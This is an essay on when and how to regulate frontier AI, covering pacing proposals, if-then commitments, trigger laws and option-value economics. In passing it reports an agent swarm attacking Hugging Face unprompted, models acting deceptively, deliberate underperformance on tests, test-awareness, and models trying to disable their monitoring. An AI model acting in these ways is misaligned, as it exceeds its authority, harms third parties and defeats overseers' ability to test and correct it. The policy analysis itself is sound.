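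People still disagree about how burdensome and how useful process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for a registration form. But judging by Amodei's 95 per cent figure, fifteen sets of documents could occupy people who would otherwise work on safety. Companies can also comply only on paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another for its own use. Documents are much more useful if an outsider with access to the company can check them.

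### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months, because the chance to prevent the risks in advance was "closing fast". It based its case on how fast the models were improving. In a year, the share of real programming problems that they could solve on one test had risen from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent. On the hardest part of a test of graduate-level science, the top score had doubled in under a year to 77 per cent, close to the 81 per cent scored by human experts. The paper did not claim that a catastrophe had nearly happened, and it conceded that the best models gave only a little more help with biological or chemical weapons than existing software and the internet did.

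Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety policies and risk tests, with some way for others to verify them. It also wanted regulators to reward policies that worked and to keep the rules simple and narrow. It warned that governments that put this off might end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing the risks.

Anthropic had an interest in the rules it proposed. It offered as a prototype for the law its own Responsible Scaling Policy, under which safeguards get stricter as models become more capable. Its rivals would have had to adopt practices that Anthropic had already paid for, and one option it suggested would have left the details to the companies. The argument could still be correct, but Anthropic knew it could comply with the rules.

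The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then California had passed SB 53 and New York had passed its RAISE Act, which takes effect only in 2027. Illinois had a similar bill, which became law in July. These are mainly transparency laws, so Anthropic had got part of what it wanted in a few states. No American law required independent testing of frontier models or let an agency block an unsafe release, and Anthropic was still asking Congress for a national transparency standard. The European Union's AI Act went further, but it passed before Anthropic wrote.

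The deadline was less final than it sounded. Two months after it passed, Amodei wrote that there was now a "unique window of opportunity" for legislation, though he thought policymakers were at least a year behind the technology. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so the warning about knee-jerk law had not come true either.

In his June essay, Amodei concedes to people who wanted to wait that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main dangers, which is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. He changed his mind about binding rules after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He now wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. His position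 is close to that of Dean Ball, who tends to ask for more evidence before heavier laws, except that Amodei thinks the evidence has arrived.

### Slowing down or stopping

By September 2026 Amodei had gone further and wanted the companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

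He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not seriously deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Whether people could use the time well is a useful test for any proposed delay. The biologists who suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 also had questions they wanted to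 settle before continuing.

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait or block models whose abilities had passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own waiting period, though of only 14 days.

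People who want development to stop consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 would not make the driver safe, and Häggström thinks Amodei's actual offer is more like 85. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports a further criticism from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They say nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so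 approving models one at a time would give companies a stamp of approval without making their models safe.

The main disagreement is over whether researchers can recognize a serious danger before it is too late. If tests and minor incidents will reveal it in time, slowing down gives people a chance to notice and respond. If a model could pass every test and still be beyond control, only stopping would help. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that warnings do come, but it doesn't show that the next one will be as mild. Computer scientists cannot yet prove that an AI system is safe, so a ban that lasts until somebody does might never end. Some supporters would accept a permanent ban on superintelligence and forgo whatever cures and other benefits it would have brought.

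Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic, the company he runs, would lose its business if one happened. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws. The draft would also have stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei proposed nearly the opposite a month later, so Congress would be wise to watch which bills Anthropic pays to support.

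### Would the work move abroad?

If only one country restricts a technology, the work may move abroad as companies relocate or foreign rivals overtake them. With dangerous technologies, the lost business may matter less than the remaining danger, because a virus that escapes from a careless laboratory abroad can still reach the country that passed the law.

Some researchers do move. In 2001, while the American government was deciding whether to pay for research on human embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Cambridge, where public money was available. But most of his American colleagues stayed, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. A frontier AI company would find it harder to leave than one biologist did, because it depends on huge data centres and a large specialist staff. Moving may not free it from regulation either, because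 the European Union's AI Act covers models on sale in Europe wherever the developer is based.

Foreign competition is a more serious problem than relocation. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Amodei replies that the United States can slow down if it protects its lead over China. The measures he favours include keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and guarding models against theft (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

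That might work as long as the controls hold and the lead is real, but it makes agreement with China harder. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments did agree that September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

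The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Very few companies would move abroad to avoid publishing their safety policies or reporting accidents, and these requirements would give foreign rivals little advantage. A halt of several years in the United States alone, however, would give those rivals time to catch up.

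## The case for preparing now and deciding later

Disclosure rules cost far less than a long halt, so a government might take the cheap steps now and leave the expensive ones until it knows more. In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI make a detailed case for doing this with AI.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

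1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years. They mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. The technology would have serious military uses, so governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree.
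4. Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

If nobody knows what the systems will be like, detailed rules written today will probably cover the wrong things. But if governments will eventually have to step in and need years to prepare, they can't do nothing now without having to improvise later. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build up their ability to regulate but hold off on most regulation.

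The argument depends most on the claim that institutions take years to build. A government that could hire the right people and set up secure ways to share secrets within a few weeks would lose little by waiting. Winter and Bullock have reason to doubt that governments can move this fast, since American and European agencies already struggle to hire AI experts even without the time pressure of a crisis.

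Most of their proposals would give governments information. Developers would send an agency confidential reports on their models' dangers and how they guard against theft, and would publish whatever isn't sensitive. Auditors would check that companies follow their own safety plans. Employees could report a serious danger even if their employer had broken no law. California's SB 53 protects employees who make such reports only if their job is to deal with catastrophic risks, so it might not protect an engineer who came across such a risk by accident.

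Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to people who want less regulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for years. Winter and Bullock thought the proposal unwise, because a ban on rules can be as hard to reverse as a rule. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might well have left the ban in place without ever passing a federal law to replace the state laws.

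The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 per cent chance of handling the most important invention in history a little better would justify the cost many times over. Yet they would accept almost no burden on innovation, because they think new technologies have usually done more good than harm and that powerful AI might prevent a war or a pandemic.

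These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a 5 per cent chance of a better outcome justifies almost any expense, it should also justify slowing companies down a little. Winter and Bullock can reply that slowing innovation might make the outcome worse, but they admit that their optimism about technology is only a rule of thumb. A finance minister also couldn't use the argument to choose between two projects, since either would be worth almost any sum. Political capital is even scarcer than money, because a senator who uses up favours on hiring reform may have none left for whistleblowers.

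### Is preparation neutral?

Libertarians worry that a government with new tools will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that they cannot rule this out. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposed measures would let officials gather information but not forbid anything.

They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, even though a country might need its president to act quickly if terrorists used AI to design a virus. Their reason was that the US Department of War appeared to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Their caution is reasonable, but a government that knows a model is dangerous and has no legal power to stop its release has fewer options than the word "optionality" suggests. Congress could grant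 that power during the crisis, but one reason to prepare in advance is that lawmaking is slow.

Preparation also helps some future governments more than others. Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument that July, and a reader replied by citing *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling from the week before. The reader said that the president can now fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it hard to build up an expert staff. A president could undo years of an agency's preparation over findings they dislike, or use its powers against opponents.

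Delaying regulation also lets the technology become more entrenched while an agency recruits staff. The option to regulate may therefore lose value even as the government gets better at regulating.

### Do information duties stay light?

The least burdensome example in *Radical Optionality* is a rule the Biden administration proposed for the most advanced AI models. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. None of the AI companies objected to the basic idea during the public consultation. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

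Other duties require more work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a detailed safety framework from each company and a separate report on how each model complies with it. Winter and Bullock would add audits, which they admit are "not quite as light-touch". Each addition makes sense, because a report is of little use if nobody checks it, but together they could become the sort of compliance work Amodei complained about.

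The number of companies may not stay at five. SB 1047, which had a $100 million cost threshold, was vetoed a few months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the base model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. If strong models keep getting cheaper, a reporting law will either miss some of them or cover small firms, for which the same paperwork is a much bigger burden.

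One way to keep the duties light is to limit what the law can require. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues and published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that companies disclose far more about how AI is automating their research, but would leave most of that disclosure voluntary. It would require companies to disclose only how they manage risks, their safety incidents and the principles they train their models to follow, and it would protect whistleblowers by law. It cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These limits are sensible, but a later Congress could go further.

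### When does "prepare" become "wait"?

Winter and Bullock would regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed," but they do not say what would make it clear. Another reader of Bullock's article said the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

Without an answer, a government could fund a small office, announce that it was preparing, and treat every new warning as a reason for further study. It would then hold the same position Dean Ball held in 2024, but with a larger budget. The budget matters because a government that has experts and inside information while it waits can react faster than one that doesn't. But people who fear that officials will always want more evidence would have little reason to feel reassured.

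This fear has some basis. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what someone in 2020 might have chosen as grounds for pausing AI development. An obvious choice would have been a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since seen models do both, or come close, and the companies kept developing AI. A good reason to agree on warning signs beforehand is that people can call any sign badly chosen once it has appeared. They could say so of this one, since the models caused no catastrophe.

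### How an if-then rule works

An if-then rule is an agreement about what will happen if a stated danger appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes how such a rule works for AI. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses chemical and biological weapons as an example.

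The rule starts with a dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Few people know how to make such weapons, and a model that could replace an expert adviser would make that help available to many more. The tripwire might be the ability to give a malicious person without specialist training a substantial chance (such as more than 10 per cent) of making one.

Next the developer needs a test. Ideally, researchers would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and a search engine, and see who managed to build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that are difficult in similar ways, but this is slow and expensive. More often they ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that answers badly is unlikely to replace an expert, but good answers don't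 prove that a model would be useful to a terrorist. Karnofsky therefore suggests that the safeguards could become compulsory while a model is still some way short of the tripwire.

The safeguards in his example must reliably keep even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. Specialists check the first condition by trying to break the protections. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not release the model or even store it, which probably means stopping work as the model nears the tripwire.

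People who disagree about the future can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will expect strict safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. Companies also learn from the rule what to work on. But Karnofsky warns that it suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. In 2024 he thought it was too early to set the details in law, though he imagined regulators might be ready in about two years.

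### What happened when Anthropic tried it

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy. He disclosed in 2024 that he is married to the company's president, so he is not a neutral judge, but his February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is candid about how the policy went.

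He believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and the written commitment gave them a shared goal. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much of their time.

The test worked less well. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial and other efforts, it still could not show convincingly that the risk was high. Karnofsky once imagined a single line that a model would visibly cross. He now describes a wide "grey zone" in which nobody can prove either safety or danger, and he expects companies to stay in it for a long time.

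The next level would have required protection against thieves backed by a foreign state. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not realistically achieve that in the roughly two years available without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something else that would slow it down as much. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked how far it had broken its promises. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

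Karnofsky predicted part of this in 2024, when he wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large profits. A law that bound every company could solve that problem within one country, but a regulator would still face the same grey zone, where tests are inconclusive.

A legislature would also struggle to revise its rules fast enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them from 2026. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that legislators could require outside audits but let companies fill in the details. Or they could create expert institutes that publish advice but cannot enforce it, and extend the institutes' powers later if the institutes earn trust.

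### Leicht's two objections

In *A Moving Target*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that conditional laws look elegant in theory but would work badly in practice. He wrote in 2025, just after the Senate vote on state AI laws, and supported transparency rules and stronger government capacity.

He doubts that anyone can write a good trigger. A vague one, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure when the law will apply to them. A precise one, such as a score on a set of tests, invites cheating, because a developer could make its model do badly on purpose. Other signals are no better. Chip purchases reveal little about what comes next, because the same chips can serve many purposes. Effects on jobs or economic growth may show up only after the danger has arrived.

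Leicht also objects on political grounds. Legislators want to show voters that they have dealt with a problem, and a conditional law may do nothing for years. He adds that it is odd to call AI the riskiest technology ever and then ask for very little.

The objection about triggers has become stronger since he wrote. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. This makes a test score a less reliable trigger, although it does not show that Astra hid its abilities. Vague triggers also remain a problem. In 2024, campaigners for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty wanted AI safety institutes to decide when AI was too close to escaping control. A commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) complained that this left the crucial details for later.

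A vague standard can still work, however. Drug regulators decide whether a medicine is safe and effective without a single threshold, and companies accept the uncertainty because the regulators have experienced staff and published precedents. A conditional AI law might work the same way if a competent agency applied it, which would require the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build.

Some laws already use triggers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. A developer would struggle to understate the figure because computing on that scale leaves bills and records, but the figure is a poor guide to what the model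 can do. GovAI says company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their danger thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

Legislators could combine the two kinds of trigger. A crude measure such as computing power would determine which models need independent testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards they need. This would reduce the temptation to cheat, but it would not eliminate the grey zone.

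Trigger laws in other fields suggest that the political objection is weaker than it sounds. By June 2022, thirteen American states had passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, some of them more than fifteen years earlier. Legislators evidently thought their voters would value a law that had no immediate effect. But those voters cared deeply about the issue, and nobody could mistake or manipulate a Supreme Court ruling. American unemployment insurance is a better model for AI because, since 1970, federal law has extended benefits in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level. Even with this law in place, Congress has passed extra extensions in most recessions because it did not think the automatic ones were enough.

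A bill could also pair a conditional restriction with immediate duties such as incident reporting, which would give legislators something to show at once. Public opinion would probably help. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling from around the November 2026 elections in which 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. That majority might not be satisfied with a law that only takes effect later, so the immediate duties would need to have a noticeable effect.

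### Policy that produces evidence

If nobody can write a good trigger yet, a government can still pass rules that help people write one later. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this in their 2025 *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They wanted governments to encourage companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted officials to monitor harm after release, and the law to protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

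Several of the same people worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. It recommends "evidence-generating policy" because existing evidence is so limited and because AI has no science of testing as rigorous as medicine's clinical trials. SB 53, which became law a few months later, requires developers to report incidents and gives whistleblowers some protection. Such rules can reveal patterns that no company sees by itself. An agency that received five reports of models trying to disable their monitoring would not dismiss them as flukes, as a developer that had seen it happen only once might.

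This brings Bommasani's group closer to Casper and colleagues, who criticized an earlier version of the proposal. Both groups now want governments to collect evidence early, though Casper and colleagues would make more of this collection compulsory.

More evidence will not settle every question. Anthropic ran a well-funded trial and stayed in the grey zone. A government could also collect evidence forever if it hasn't decided what the evidence is for. The earlier version of the proposal, from 2024, addressed this by calling for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm, to possible responses. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. The blueprint would commit a government to less, because it lists only candidate responses, but it would require officials to say in advance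 what they might do and why.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter describing the pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the most advanced work.

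The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don’t want a pause". CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) got this wrong in its headline.

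They asked for tools because a coordinated slowdown would fail without them. A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and in July 2026 nobody could check this reliably. Competing companies that agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law. Somebody would also have to decide when to start, what work to restrict and when to stop. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing partly in response to the letter, want the government to define thresholds at which automated research becomes severely risky, and to fund technology that would let distrustful countries verify an agreement. But they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

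Because the letter asked only for preparation, people who disagreed about whether to slow AI development could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while another OpenAI employee was against stopping. Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one (quoted in Mowshowitz). His signature suggests that some people who want to wait for evidence before restricting AI will still support preparing to restrict it.

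Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter played down the danger. He doubted that better security or oversight would help against machines that improve themselves. Other critics saw the beginnings of an international tyranny. They were partly right, because tools for slowing AI make a slowdown more likely, which is presumably why some of the signatories want them. But without the tools, a frightened government would have to choose between doing nothing and taking crude measures.

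The companies also had little to lose by asking for tools. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company in favour of pacing had named a model it would delay. Anthropic did not name one until November. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws wanted more than preparation, and in a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

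By December, researchers had published many proposals for slowing AI, but according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, "nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like".

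## Which mistake is harder to undo

The three views first differ on which mistake is harder to undo. Dean Ball mainly fears rules that nobody can repeal, while people who want early action fear irreversible harm. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests and pollution.

### Option value

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who compare the road with the forest's average expected value will build too often, because they could still build the road next year but could not restore an old forest after destroying it.

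An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the road is worth 10, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds. The forest's average value is 9, so planners deciding now would build. If they wait until they know the forest's value, they will build if it is 0 and get 10, or keep the forest if it is 18 and get 18. That averages 14, which is 4 more than building now. The extra 4 is option value, and it would justify putting up with the traffic for some time.

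*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes a similar argument about developing wild land. Economists often call the idea "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and people can learn something by waiting.

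People do not always learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land. That is roughly true of some questions in biology, since researchers can learn how to detect an engineered virus without anyone releasing one. It is less true of AI. If officials learn about its harms mainly by watching people use it, holding it back also delays the learning. This is a reason to adopt AI sooner where people could easily stop using it.

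Arrow, Fisher and Henry treated development as the irreversible step, so in their work option value favours caution. Ball reasons the same way but treats the law as the irreversible step.

### Damage and policy can both be irreversible

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) puts two kinds of irreversibility in one model. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollution stays in the air or water for decades, which is a reason to act now. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out both considerations.

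Whether to act now or wait depends on how much of the spending can be recovered and how long the pollution lasts. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, imagines a pollutant that would cost $2 billion to eliminate. Eliminating it would prevent $2.5 billion of damage at today's estimate of the harm, but in ten years people will learn whether the harm from each ton is 50 per cent lower or 50 per cent higher than that estimate, with equal odds. If the government can never recover the $2 billion, waiting is better by about $87 million. If it could recover 90 per cent by reversing the policy, acting now would be better by $98 million. Acting now would also be better, by $162 million, if the money were unrecoverable but the pollutant broke down half as fast. These margins are small compared with the $2 billion cost, so a modest change in how reversible the spending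 or the pollution is can change the answer.

Pindyck also made the harm more uncertain without changing its average, so that each ton would do either no harm or twice the estimated harm. Waiting was then better by $506 million, even though the worst case had become worse. A government that waits will still adopt the policy in the bad case. It gains from waiting because it avoids wasting $2 billion in the good case, which had improved.

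This reasoning suits a pollutant better than a pandemic, because it assumes the government can still do something useful after learning that the threat is serious. Pindyck's pollutant does its damage a little each year, so a ten-year delay adds ten years of extra pollution. An engineered virus could do most of its damage during the delay.

Pindyck also found a reason to start small. When a government can choose how much to cut emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last, whether it should act now or wait depends on the cost of the first cuts. Lowering the cost of the first ton from $4,000 to $1,000 was enough to make acting now better than waiting. By analogy, a government could require incident reports now and wait for more evidence before licensing AI models.

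### When the prospect of learning justifies caution

Some people argue that we can wait before restricting anything because we will soon have better science, while others see the same prospect as a reason to be careful until then. In 2000, three economists at Toulouse worked out when the second group is right, using a model of people who consume something that may prove toxic.

In this model, the prospect of better information later has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. People can adjust their behaviour once they know the danger, which makes the future less risky and lets them consume more now. But they can make better use of the knowledge if they have not already consumed too much, which is a reason to consume less now. The second effect is larger only if people's "prudence", which measures how much they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion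 to risk.

In the formula economists use most often, this means a number called relative risk aversion must be below 1. At exactly 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they start rich or poor. Many estimates are above 1, so the prospect of learning may well be a reason for less caution.

Irreversibility is a separate reason for more caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that this reason applies more widely than economists had recognized. But it can fail when people are very reluctant to consume less in one period in return for more in another. "We will know more soon" is therefore a weak argument for either side until somebody says what will no longer be possible by then.

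### A worked example

An invented example shows what the three views would have to agree on. There are two periods, and people learn at the end of the first whether a danger is severe. The chance that it is severe is 0.1. A catastrophe costs 100, and rules that prevent it cost 2 in each period. If the danger is severe and there are no rules in the first period, a catastrophe strikes in that period with probability q. If the danger turns out not to be severe, a government that has made rules repeals them with probability r. In the second period, the government always has rules in place if they are needed.

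A government that acts early loses 2 in the first period. In the second, it loses 2 again if the danger is severe, which adds 0.2 on average. It also loses 2 if the danger is not severe but the rules survive, which adds 1.8 × (1 − r) on average. The expected total loss is 2.2 + 1.8(1 − r).

A government that waits loses nothing in the first period unless catastrophe strikes, so its expected loss in that period is 10q (0.1 × q × 100). Rules in the second period add the same 0.2, for a total of 0.2 + 10q.

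Acting is therefore better than waiting when q is above 0.20 if repeal is certain. If repeal is impossible, the threshold nearly doubles to 0.38, so a government should tolerate more risk before it acts.

Suppose the government can prepare instead, at a cost of 0.3, and that preparing halves q. The total cost is then 0.5 + 5q. Preparing is better than waiting when q is above 0.06. It is better than acting when q is below 0.34 if repeal is certain, or below 0.70 if repeal is impossible. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

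| Chance q of early catastrophe if the danger is severe | Wait | Prepare | Act, repeal certain | Act, repeal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.20 | 3.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 0.80 | 8.20 | 4.50 | 2.20 | 4.00 |

Preparation does well over a wide range, but mostly because the example assumes that it is effective and involves only a small loss. The result depends just as much on the other numbers. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, acting would be better than waiting once q passed 0.02 (if repeal were certain) or 0.038 (if the law were never repealed). If the chance of severe danger were 0.01 instead of 0.1, acting would never be better, and even preparation would be worthwhile only when q was above 0.6. People who agree about how hard laws are to repeal can therefore still disagree about policy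 if they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Collingridge's worry has a modest effect here. Suppose that waiting lets the technology become so entrenched that rules in the second period cost 6 instead of 2. When repeal is certain, the point at which acting beats waiting falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The drop is small because the government needs those rules only one time in ten.

### What preparation has to achieve

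The weakest assumption in the example is that preparation halves q. In the first period nobody knows whether the danger is severe, so hiring experts and collecting reports does not by itself prevent anything. Preparation can lower q by providing physical protection, such as better masks or stronger security around an AI model. It can also show sooner whether the danger is severe. If the danger is equally likely to strike at any time in the first period, finding out halfway through and acting that day would roughly halve the risk.

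People who favour preparation therefore have to show either that their measures would protect people directly, or that the measures would produce convincing evidence early and somebody would use it. Winter and Bullock's proposals for AI are mostly about information, so they depend on producing such evidence and on somebody using it. Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help people make biological weapons are a discouraging example, because the results were inconclusive.

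Preparation can be worthwhile even if it cuts the risk by less than half. When q is 0.2, it is better than either waiting or acting if it cuts the risk by more than 15 per cent. When q is 0.5, it has to cut the risk by 66 per cent to be better than acting when repeal is certain, but only by 30 per cent when repeal is impossible. If reporting duties and audits grew until preparation cost as much as the rules themselves, it would never be better than acting when repeal is certain.

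The example also assumes that the government always acts once it knows the danger is severe. Suppose instead that a government without rules passes them only half the time, and that if it doesn't, catastrophe is as likely in the second period as in the first. Acting early is then better than waiting when q is above 0.14 if repeal is certain, or above 0.26 if it is impossible. Even if preparation halves the risk in both periods, the value of q above which acting early is better than preparing falls from 0.34 to 0.24 if repeal is certain, and from 0.70 to 0.48 if it is impossible.

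A legislature that is too divided to repeal bad laws may also be unable to pass good ones. In the extreme case, a government never repeals a rule and never adds one later. It must choose between rules that cost 4 over the two periods and a risk that costs 20q, so acting is better when q is above 0.20, the same threshold as for a perfectly flexible government. Ball's point that laws are hard to undo is therefore a much better argument for waiting if the government can still legislate quickly when it has to.

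### Adopting a risky technology while learning about it

Economists have recently built models of this problem for AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that makes many industries more productive but might also do great damage through misuse. Society learns about this risk over time. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster, because people have more reason to think it is safe as time passes without a disaster.

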